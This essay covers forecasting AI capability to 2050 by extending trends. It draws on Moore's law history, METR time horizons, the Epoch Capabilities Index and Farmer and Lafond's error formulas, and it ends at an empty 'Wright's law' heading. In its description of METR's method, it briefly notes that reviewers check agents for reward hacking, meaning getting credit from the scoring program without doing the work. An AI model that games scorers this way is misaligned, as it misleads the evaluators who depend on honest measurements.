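# Forecasting AI to 2050 by Extending Trends, and Planning for When the Trends Break

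## Moore's law, doubling times and the question about 2050

In trend extrapolation, a forecaster measures how fast a quantity has grown in the past and assumes that the growth will continue. In artificial intelligence (AI), forecasters apply this method to the computing power used in AI systems, the price of that computing power, and scores that track what the systems can do. Some extend the trends as far as 2050. The best-known precedent is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. Engineers and planners used it for decades to forecast progress in computers.

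### What Moore observed

In 1965 *Electronics* magazine asked Gordon Moore, who directed research at the early chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the next ten years of his industry. Moore based his forecast, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), on cost. An integrated circuit is a piece of silicon that carries many components, such as transistors and resistors. Putting more components on each circuit spreads the cost of the silicon, but beyond some point defects spoil so many circuits that the cost per component rises again. At any given time, some number of components per circuit gives the lowest cost per component, and in 1965 that number was about 50. Moore found that it had roughly doubled every year, saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, and predicted that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

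Moore had only five data points. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) recalled that his line began with a single transistor in 1959 and ended with a circuit of 50 to 60 components in 1965. Sixteen yearly doublings from one component in 1959 give 2^16, or 65,536, which matches his forecast for 1975. In a September 1997 interview, Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, he said that he had no feeling for how precise the estimate was and that the precision hardly mattered, because he only wanted to show that integrated circuits would make electronics cheap. The forecast still did well, as the most complex chip on his updated chart for 1975 had about 32,000 components, one doubling short after a decade.

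By then he expected growth to slow. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into its causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called circuit and device cleverness, meaning designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. The newest memory chips wasted almost none, so he thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Without it, he wrote, the pace might fall to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

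The slope changed at once, several years earlier than Moore had predicted. His breakdown of the trend had pointed to an immediate change, but he delayed it in his forecast because he knew that Intel, which he had co-founded in 1968, was about to launch two denser memories of a new type. Stray radiation from the packaging corrupted the data in such chips, and they never reached the market.

### Why the curve held

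Engineers kept chips on the curve, at growing expense. Physics does not set a doubling time of one year or two. Moore told Scientific American that Intel would spend about $2.5 billion on research and development in 1997, roughly a tenth of the industry's total, and that advances his colleagues had once made rather casually now took teams of PhDs. He called the law "a self-fulfilling prophecy" because companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive, so they paid for the work.

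Mollick's (2006) history of Moore's law describes how competition forced companies to keep up with its pace. The cost of making memory chips fell quickly as volume rose, so the first company to sell a new generation could undercut everyone who came later. For the 64-kilobit generation, American firms tried ambitious new designs and ran into delays, while Japanese firms upgraded their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. Before there were foreign rivals, such delays would have postponed the whole generation and slowed the trend, but now a company that fell behind lost its customers.

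Accounts differ on when the observation became a target. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation (2020)*, a business history of Fairchild and Intel, holds that Moore designed the law as a tool to drive innovation and sell chips, and that he and his associates later set up industry roadmaps to fix the pace. But Moore told Fortune in 2002 that the law did not drive Intel at first, and that the company had really pushed it only over the last few generations of technology. Founders' memories are weak evidence about their own motives. Still, both accounts agree that companies eventually planned around the curve, and a trend of that kind can end because money runs out as well as because chips reach physical limits.

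The law also looks steadier in hindsight than it was. Mollick points out that Moore's 1975 chart shows no chips from 1965 to 1968, because Moore plotted only chips near the limit of what was possible and could find none in those years. The quantity being measured also changed, from the number of components at the lowest cost to the density of memory chips and later the speed of processors. Moore joked in 1995 that the name had come to cover almost anything in the industry that made a straight line on the right kind of graph paper. Sources also differ on the doubling time. Many writers give 18 months, a figure Moore denied ever using. An article from the Electrochemical Society puts the average for 1975 to 2001 at two years, while Mollick's own fit to the density of memory chips gives about 26 months.

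Moore never thought his law would hold forever. At an Intel event, he said that exponential growth in anything physical comes to an end, and that he expected a real limit within ten to fifteen years (Fortune, 2007).

### Exponential growth and the logarithmic scale

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every period, and exponentially when it gains the same percentage. An exponential rate is usually stated as a doubling time, which *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (Berleant, Kodali and colleagues, 2021) defines as the period over which a technology roughly doubles in some measure of performance, or of performance per dollar. A quantity that starts at Q and doubles every d years reaches Q × 2^(t/d) after t years. Both quantities in the table below start at 1. Every two years, the linear one gains 1 and the exponential one doubles.

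| Years from start | Linear growth | Exponential growth | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | 32 | 5 |
| 20 | 11 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 24 | 13 | 4,096 | 12 |

After two years nobody could tell the two apart. After 24 years one is more than 300 times the other.

An ordinary chart of the exponential column is nearly useless because the last few values are so large that all the earlier ones look close to zero. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 2,048 to 4,096. The height on this chart is in effect the last column of the table. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper, and a bend means the growth rate has changed.

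Fitting one line to all the data can easily hide a change in the trend. Berleant and colleagues fitted a line to the working lives of spacecraft sent to explore other bodies in the solar system and got a doubling time of 7 years. Much of that improvement came before the 1990s. For NASA's missions after 1990 alone, the doubling time was 17 years. Over 24 years, a 7-year doubling time would make lifespans about eleven times as long as today's, while a 17-year doubling time would make them less than three times as long.

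### How computing power becomes AI capability

Most current AI systems are neural networks, very large collections of adjustable numbers (parameters) that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers train a network on examples. A language model, for instance, learns by predicting the next piece of a text. The training program compares the prediction with the real text, computes an error score (the loss), and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it. It repeats this over trillions of pieces of text. Developers then usually train the model further on tasks where they can reward good answers.

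All of this comes down to arithmetic. One arithmetic operation on a computer is a FLOP (short for floating-point operation), and the total number that go into training a model is its training compute. Constantin, in *The Transistor Cliff*, an essay on the limits of chips, writes training compute as a product:

training compute = training time × number of processors × peak speed of each × utilization

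Utilization is the share of time that processors spend calculating instead of waiting for data, and she puts it at 30 to 75 percent. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second carry out about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent utilization.

Better hardware makes each processor faster. Spending pays for more processors and longer runs. Better algorithms (model designs and training methods) either keep the processors busier or get the same result from fewer operations. More training compute generally produces a better model. Constantin cites a 2020 OpenAI finding that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent.

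Faster chips explain little of the growth in training compute so far. Constantin reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the training compute of leading models grew about 100-million-fold between 2012 and 2023. She also gives a doubling time of roughly two years for the speed of AI processors, which yields a factor of about 45 over eleven years. If these figures are right, the other terms in the formula account for a factor of about two million, and utilization cannot have supplied much of it. Most of it must have come from spending more money on additional processors and longer runs. A 2012 forecast of training compute based on Moore's law alone would have missed nearly all of the increase.

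The loss is a poor guide to what a model is good for, so researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. METR is a research organization that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks, drawn largely from software engineering and research. From the results, METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR found that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

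### What a 2050 forecast may mean

Someone who asks for a forecast of AI in 2050 may want to know about inputs, such as how much computing power a developer will be able to buy, or about capability, meaning which tasks AI systems will be able to do. They may also want to know about AI's effects on jobs, wars, medicine and the distribution of wealth.

Moore's 1965 article contained all three kinds of prediction. The forecast of 65,000 components was about an input. Moore also predicted larger and more powerful processing units, which is a claim about capability, and home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable communications equipment, which would change how people lived. He was right about these as well, but he had a curve only for the components and their cost, and he could not use it to predict when a family would buy a computer.

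Predicting capability from inputs requires a second model, and predicting effects from capability requires a third, which has to account for prices, laws and habits. Each step adds its own error. Even the gap between test results and useful work is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths projected from benchmark scores with data on the use of AI inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

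How much this matters for 2050 depends on the growth rates. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if both measures doubled every seven months, real work would trail the benchmarks by about three years. That would be a minor correction to a 2050 forecast. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening. If that continues, the two measures have different doubling times, and over decades that difference would produce a gap much larger than today's.

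### How many doublings fit into 24 years

The 24 years from 2026 to 2050 allow 12 doublings at Moore's revised pace of one every two years, which is growth by a factor of about 4,000. At METR's doubling time of seven months, there would be about 41 doublings, a factor of more than two trillion. At 3.6 months, the faster recent pace associated with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), there would be 80 doublings, a factor of about 10^24.

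With this many doublings, small errors in the rate become very large errors in the result. METR measured a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, which it rounds to seven months. Over 24 years, the rounding alone changes the result by a factor of 12. An error of the same proportion in a two-year doubling time would change it by a factor of about two. The choice of period matters even more. METR also gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, which would mean about 67 doublings by 2050 instead of 41.

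Time horizons may stop making sense as a measure long before 2050. In January 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. Forty-one doublings would turn that into a task that takes a person more than a billion years, and nobody could set such a task or check how long it takes.

Moore ran into the same absurdity in his 1995 paper when he plotted the semiconductor industry's sales against world economic output. The industry accounted for about 0.1 percent of that output in 1986. If the trend continued, it would reach 1 percent by about 2005, 10 percent by about 2025, and the entire world economy by mid-century. He concluded that the industry's growth had to slow "relatively soon". Because the cost of chip factories was rising faster than revenue, he also concluded that money would limit the technology at least as much as engineering did.

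## Choosing the quantity to extrapolate

Before fitting a trend, a forecaster has to choose which quantity to extrapolate. The four main candidates for AI are training compute, METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI, which combines many benchmarks into one score), and the share of real work that AI systems complete without help. Training compute has the longest record but is the least informative about what AI can do. The share of real work completed is closest to what most people want to know, but its record covers only months.

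| Measure | What it measures | Record | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic spent on training a model | Since 2012 or earlier | When developers keep the figure private, or improve models by other means |
| Time horizon | Length of self-contained task, mostly in software, at which a model succeeds half the time | Since 2019 | Above 16 hours in the version 1.1 tasks, and on work that a program cannot score |
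| ECI | A model's position on a scale fitted to many benchmarks | Since early 2023 or before | When models have very different strengths, or when few models do well on the hardest benchmarks |
| Success on real work | Share of delegated tasks that AI completes without help | Since March 2026 at OpenAI | When people change what they delegate |

### Training compute

Training compute has a more stable unit than any benchmark, because a FLOP in 2026 is the same as a FLOP in 2012. Training compute also has no maximum. But it doesn't account for better algorithms or the computing a model does while working on a task, so two models with equal training compute can differ widely in ability.

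Public data on compute is also becoming scarcer. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones from public data, concluded that the data could not support a forecast, and audited the data instead. The audit covers 62 systems up to August 2026. Costa found no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed systems, whose developers do not release the parameters, including every closed system from 2026 in the sample. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate, but none had a METR time horizon in Costa's data. Only seven of the 62 systems had both.

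Converting compute into capability requires a compute figure and a capability measure for the same systems. A line through seven points will look smooth enough, but as Costa points out, it cannot show whether compute, algorithms, data or the testing method caused the improvement. Developers also choose what to disclose, so the gaps are not random. Costa picked the systems for this purpose, so the percentages do not describe AI systems in general. Still, the missing figures are for the newest closed models, the ones a forecaster would most want.

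### From human working time to a time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, because that time predicts well which tasks AI models fail. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the method, suggests that this is because AI agents, models that act through software tools over many steps, have more trouble carrying out long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for any single step. People can also picture a two-hour task, and METR's chart spread widely. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs."

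METR first measures how long the tasks take people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which averages their logarithms, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or the times of people who checked the task for errors. The contractors start each task without background, like new hires, so an employee who already knew the code would often finish sooner.

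METR then runs each AI agent six times on every task. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit from the scoring program without doing the work, and correct the scores. From the successes and failures, METR fits a logistic curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, p is the model's predicted chance of success, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is σ(0), or 50 percent.

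Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of two hours and β is 0.6, with logarithms to base 2, so that each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6. The model then has a 65 percent chance of completing a one-hour task, 35 percent for a four-hour task and 14 percent for a 16-hour task. Its 80 percent horizon is 24 minutes.

A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of success on two-hour tasks on average, but its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. METR would not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a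 thousand people could each do one.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of h against release date for the models that led the field when they came out, and draws a straight line through them. The slope gives the doubling time. (Forecasters dispute whether an exponential or an S-curve describes the points better.)

### Three doubling times and a ceiling

METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025. In January 2026, it used version 1.1 of its task suite to estimate a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. The old tasks had given 165 days for the same period, so changing the tasks shortened the estimate by about a fifth, though the two sets of models also differed slightly. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have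 a slightly different mix of difficulty and so follow a slightly different trend.

Costa compared the two versions on the seven systems that had results on both. On a logarithmic scale, the fitted slope between old and new horizons was 1.206, with a 95 percent interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so a doubling on the old tasks corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 on the new ones. A forecaster who combined old and new results without correcting for this would see an acceleration caused by the change of test. Seven systems are too few to make the correction precise. Costa calculates that detecting a 10 percent mismatch would require about 31 systems.

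METR changed the tasks again for the update behind the 3.6-month figure (about 110 days), which Kinniment and colleagues published on November 20, 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some of the drop from 131 to 110 days may again come from the new tasks, though METR also saw doubling speed up within version 1.1, where the doubling time since 2024 was only 89 days.

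METR needed longer tasks because the best models succeeded at almost all of the old ones. The point where such a model's success curve crosses 50 percent lies beyond most of the data, so its position depends on a few tasks. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had human times for only five of them. The resulting estimates are imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

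Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. But in January her median forecast for the best model at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and by early March she thought that was much too low. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the version 1.1 suite. That limit is only 1.6 doublings above METR's 320-minute estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, so at 131 days per doubling, the suite had about seven months of use left when that model came out.

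### How well the horizon holds up

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

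An error that makes every human time too long by the same factor raises the whole line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. Such an error could arise if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger contractors, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check. The method of analysis can also change the slope. METR (2026) reported in March that results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models approached the top of the task suite. It had just corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent but affected older models less.

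A deeper problem is that equal multiples of human time may not be equal increases in difficulty for an AI. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) drops METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and estimates the relationship from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 2-minute one. Outside that range, it is close to a straight line. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

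On the version 1.1 tasks, GPT-4, from 2023, has a horizon of about three and a half minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025, has a horizon of an hour. The leading models crossed the flat stretch between those two releases, so some of the growth in that period took less improvement than the same growth would take today. If anything, that makes the continued fast doubling since then more impressive.

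The tasks in version 1.1 also differ from much real work in that a program can check whether the agent succeeded. Reinforcement learning, training that rewards good results, works best on such tasks, and developers have used it heavily for programming and mathematics. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in those two fields, but warned that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to verify. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they do substantially worse when scored on the whole piece of work instead of by an automatic test.

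The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the broader tests and was not surprised by the results, according to Newsroom America. Two tasks are too few to establish a separate trend for judgment, but they show that a model can have a very long horizon on software and still fail at a part of research that METR's staff do routinely. In other fields METR has found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

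### How the ECI links benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful for only a short time. At first every model scores near zero, and within a few years or even months the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI, which joins many short records into a long one. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

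score = σ(α(C − D))

A model scores 50 percent on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is large when a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, because scores then climb quickly as capability rises. The formula resembles METR's, but here difficulty comes from AI models' scores instead of how long the tasks take people.

Models with results on more than one benchmark provide the link. For example, an easy benchmark might have a difficulty of 0 and a harder one an unknown difficulty, both with a slope of 1. An old model scores 50 percent on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 0. A middle model scores 73 percent on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 1. It scores 27 percent on the harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2. A new model scores 73 percent on the harder benchmark, so its capability is 3. The old and new models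 have no benchmark in common, but the middle model's scores put them on the same scale, three units apart.

Ho and colleagues solved for all the unknowns at once, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Many scales would fit the data equally well, so they fixed one by giving WinoGrande, an older language benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, about one unit apart. (The published ECI uses the same method with rescaled numbers.) The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

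One number cannot capture everything about a model. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. The method also tends to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost every score on them is still close to zero. This creates uncertainty at the top of the scale, where any forecast has to start.

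To give the units a meaning, Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that turns capability into a METR time horizon, in minutes:

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

They fitted it on about 60 percent of the models in METR's original data and checked it on the rest, where it explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. A yearly gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, so horizons would double about every four months, or every 3.4 to 5.0 months across the interval for yearly growth.

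Progress on the ECI is thus a straight line, while the same models' time horizons grow exponentially. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, unlike temperature, where one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. If so, nobody can settle whether AI ability itself is growing exponentially. A forecaster can still predict when a measure will reach a given value, provided that value corresponds to something people care about.

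The four-month figure is only partly independent support for METR's trend, because METR's data went into the conversion. This kind of dependence is common in the field. Costa counted 71 substantive quantitative results in the audited record, and 52 of them, or 73 percent, came from METR's time horizon program. By a standard index of concentration, the record is equivalent to fewer than two equally represented sources. Because the 52 results share tasks, reviewers and curve fitting, they can all be wrong in the same direction. Costa does not blame METR, whose openness about its limitations made much of the audit possible. Other groups have not run comparable programs for long enough.

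### Success on real work

AI companies have begun to publish data on how their own staff use AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) covers tasks that its researchers delegated to coding agents. The agents completed 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23 percent in March.

Averages of this kind depend on the mix of tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running models after training). An even mix of the two would give a success rate of 52 percent, and three checks for every coding task would give about 66 percent.

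Naam's 33-fold and 41-fold gaps rest on data like these. They are the gaps between internal results and the time horizons that a conversion from ECI predicts for matching models. The gaps grow when Naam compares the internal results with the best model available on September 1. The conversion gives that model an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of rapid progress, does worse than the matched conversion, with ratios of 111 and 114.

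Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict. The success rates for two-to-four-hour tasks imply faster growth. If success falls with task length as in the earlier example, with β at 0.6, the rise from 23 to 46 percent corresponds to 1.75 doublings of the horizon. Over the eight months from March to November, that is a doubling about every four and a half months, close to METR's rate. A flatter curve would imply even faster growth. Both calculations are correct, but they use different months and different success rates. Together they suggest that the agents improved more on work they got right about half the time than on work they could do reliably.

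There are several replies to Naam, some of them good. One is that part of the gap could be an error in the benchmark figure, introduced by the conversion. Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to the models in METR's first data set, whose horizons were at most a few hours, and 26.7 hours at 80 percent success is far outside that range. It also exceeds the 16 hours up to which METR trusts its version 1.1 tasks.

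Another reply is that researchers change what they delegate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes agents taking on increasingly complex tasks as well as succeeding more often. If researchers hand over harder two-hour tasks every month, a measure based on length alone will understate the improvement. But people rarely delegate tasks they expect the agent to fail, which biases the measure in the opposite direction. To tell which effect is larger, we would need a fixed sample of tasks or a difficulty rating that does not depend on length.

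Some real tasks may also be impossible, such as finding a bug that does not exist or making an unworkable idea work. If 15 percent of delegated tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94 percent of the possible ones to succeed at 80 percent overall. With β at 0.6, that would cut the 80 percent horizon to a fifth of its former length, but the 50 percent horizon only to two thirds. A 33-fold gap would shrink to less than sevenfold. If 20 percent of tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80 percent horizon, however capable it was. This is a strong reason to distrust the exact size of Naam's ratios. A record of how often people succeed at the same delegated tasks would show how much it matters.

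Anthropic may be well ahead of the two companies that Naam examined, but it has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

Together these replies could explain much of the gap, though probably not all of it. METR had already reported that agents do worse on messy tasks and under stricter scoring, so horizons on real work should be shorter than on its tests. The ratio will vary with the company, the success rate and the mix of tasks. A forecaster can use METR's horizon to estimate how fast agents improve on well-specified software work, but it is not the length of task that a company can hand over to them.

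### A checklist for accepting a measure

Costa proposes five questions to ask before fitting a trend. They cover the target, the overlap between data sets, version changes, testing conditions and the independence of sources. The first five points below adapt these questions, and the other three follow from the problems with time horizons.

1. Write down which tasks the forecast is about, and check that the measure covers them. A trend in self-contained software tasks cannot date the automation of management.
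2. Count the systems that have data on both the predictor and the outcome. If the newest models are missing, find out why before assuming that they resemble the others.
3. Do not join two versions of a benchmark until the same systems have results on both. Choose systems from across the whole range of scores, because a link based on similar models will miss a change in slope.
4. Record the tools, the computing budget and the scoring method behind each result. A model can gain simply because the tester let it work longer.
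5. Count independent testing programs as well as data points, and widen the error range if one program supplies most of the evidence.
6. Work out how many doublings remain before the best model reaches the top of the test. If the answer is one or two, plan for a replacement now, and test current models on both versions while the old one still works.
7. Decide what success rate the intended use requires before looking at the trend. Half the time may be enough for a draft that someone will check, but not for an unattended change to a bank's software.
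8. Compare the measure with real work at two or more dates. If the ratio stays constant, the forecaster can correct for it with a fixed delay. If it keeps widening, real work needs a trend of its own.

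## Fitting a trend and stating its error

A forecast for 2050 needs a growth rate and an error range, and both depend on how the forecaster treats past departures from the trend. Suppose computing power usually doubles every two years but grew much more slowly last year. One forecaster expects it to catch up with the old trend line, while another expects the usual growth rate to resume from the lower level. Their central forecasts for 2050 will be close, but their error ranges will be very different.

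### Regression and the random walk

The usual way to fit a trend is regression on time, which assumes that the quantity catches up. Let y be the natural logarithm of the quantity, so that exponential growth is a straight line. Then

y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

where μ is the growth rate per year and e(t) is the distance from the line in year t. Each year's distance is independent of the last, so a bad year has no effect on later ones.

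Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use a random walk with drift instead:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

In a random walk, each year starts from where the last one ended and adds the usual growth μ and a random shock n(t). If a shock leaves computing power 10 percent below the trend, it stays 10 percent below in every later year unless other shocks cancel the gap. Farmer and Lafond study costs, for which μ is negative, but the algebra is the same for a quantity that grows. They found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially for the next few years.

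To estimate the growth rate, the forecaster averages the last m yearly changes. The values in between cancel, which leaves

g = (y(t) − y(t−m)) / m

so the estimate g depends only on the first and last values. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest value plus τ years of growth at this rate.

This makes the method sensitive to a bad measurement at either end. METR's time horizons are often uncertain by a factor of two, and a measurement error, unlike a real shock, does not carry over into the next year. Regression averages out such errors, so METR has good reason to use it for the slope, but the error range of a forecast decades ahead should still let shocks accumulate.

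### How the error grows

The forecast can miss because the estimated growth rate is wrong and because new shocks arrive:

error = τ(μ − g) + n(t+1) + … + n(t+τ)

Suppose the shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of K. The τ future shocks then have a total variance of τK². Since g is an average of m changes, its variance is K²/m, and projecting it over τ years multiplies that by τ². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add:

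variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the brackets would remain even if the forecaster knew the growth rate exactly. The τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated growth rate. It is the larger term when τ exceeds m, which is the case for most AI forecasts for 2050 because they cover a longer period than the data behind them.

The formula needs two corrections. The forecaster has to estimate K from the same m changes, so a normal distribution gives too narrow a range. Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom allows for this, and has fatter tails when there are few data. Good and bad years also tend to come in runs, which statisticians call autocorrelation. To allow for it, Farmer and Lafond let part of each shock carry over into the next year:

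n(t) = v(t) + θv(t−1)

Here the v's are independent and θ sets the size of the carry-over. The variance becomes K²A/(1 + θ²), where

A = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)

This reduces to the simple formula when θ is 0. Raising θ to 0.63, the value Farmer and Lafond chose, nearly doubles the variance of a long forecast.

### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts, which forecast past events using only the data available before them. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene, beer and milk, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they used six years of data to forecast costs in every later year up to 20 years ahead, then moved the six-year window forward a year and repeated the process, producing 6,391 forecasts in all.

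The errors grew with τ + τ²/m, as predicted, but without carry-over the formula predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. Setting θ to 0.63 gave a good match at all 20 distances. Farmer and Lafond chose that value to fit these errors, so some agreement was guaranteed, and estimating θ from the cost records gave only about 0.25. Still, a single value might not have fit the errors at every distance from one to 20 years ahead.

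Several of the cost records contain structural breaks, meaning lasting changes in the trend, and the hindcast errors include their effects. Farmer and Lafond concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. They also found that longer records gave smaller errors, up to a length of 16 yearly changes. Beyond that length, they had too few technologies to compare.

The real errors for a new technology are probably larger than these. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose cost rose by about 14 percent a year in their data. A forecaster in 1970 would not have known to leave it out. Costs also tended to fall more slowly than predicted in forecasts more than 11 years ahead. Extending the test to 73 years ahead changed little, but every forecast beyond 34 years was for the price of American milk.

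### A 24-year forecast with error bars

Suppose a quantity has doubled every two years over a record of 15 yearly changes. K is 0.2, so growth in a typical year is about 20 percent above or below the trend. The central forecast for 24 years ahead is 12 doublings, or 4,096-fold growth. For the error:

τ + τ²/m = 24 + 576/15 = 62.4

standard deviation = 0.2 × √62.4 = 1.58

95 percent range = e^(1.96 × 1.58), or a factor of about 22 either way

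So growth could be anywhere from about 185-fold to about 90,000-fold. A factor of 22 is four and a half doublings, so in 2050 the quantity could be nine years ahead of or behind the trend.

Regression on time would give a much narrower range for the same data. If shocks of this size accumulated, 16 yearly values would typically scatter around a fitted line with a standard deviation of about 0.22. The standard regression formula would then give a range of only a factor of 2.4 either way. That is too narrow, because it implies that 24 years of events could move the quantity by little more than one doubling.

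With seven yearly changes and K at 0.5, the simple formula gives a factor of about 24,000. The bottom of the range is a sixth of the starting level, so the record is too short and noisy to show that the quantity will grow at all. The two corrections widen both ranges further, although the carry-over formula is only approximate for records this short.

| Yearly changes (m) | Yearly noise (K) | Simple formula | With carry-over (θ = 0.63) | With carry-over and Student's t |
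|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.2 | 22 | 66 | 98 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 24,000 | 670,000 | 19 million |

*Factor either way in the 95 percent range, 24 years ahead.*

In Farmer and Lafond's data, K was 0.24 for transistors, 0.38 for DRAM memory chips and 0.83 for DNA sequencing. A K of 0.2 therefore suits a steady hardware trend, while 0.5 suits a younger technology that is improving faster. Technologies that improved faster were also noisier, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. METR's doubling time of 196 days is a yearly rate of about 1.3, faster than any of the 53 technologies. This formula would give it a K near 1.

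### Wright's law

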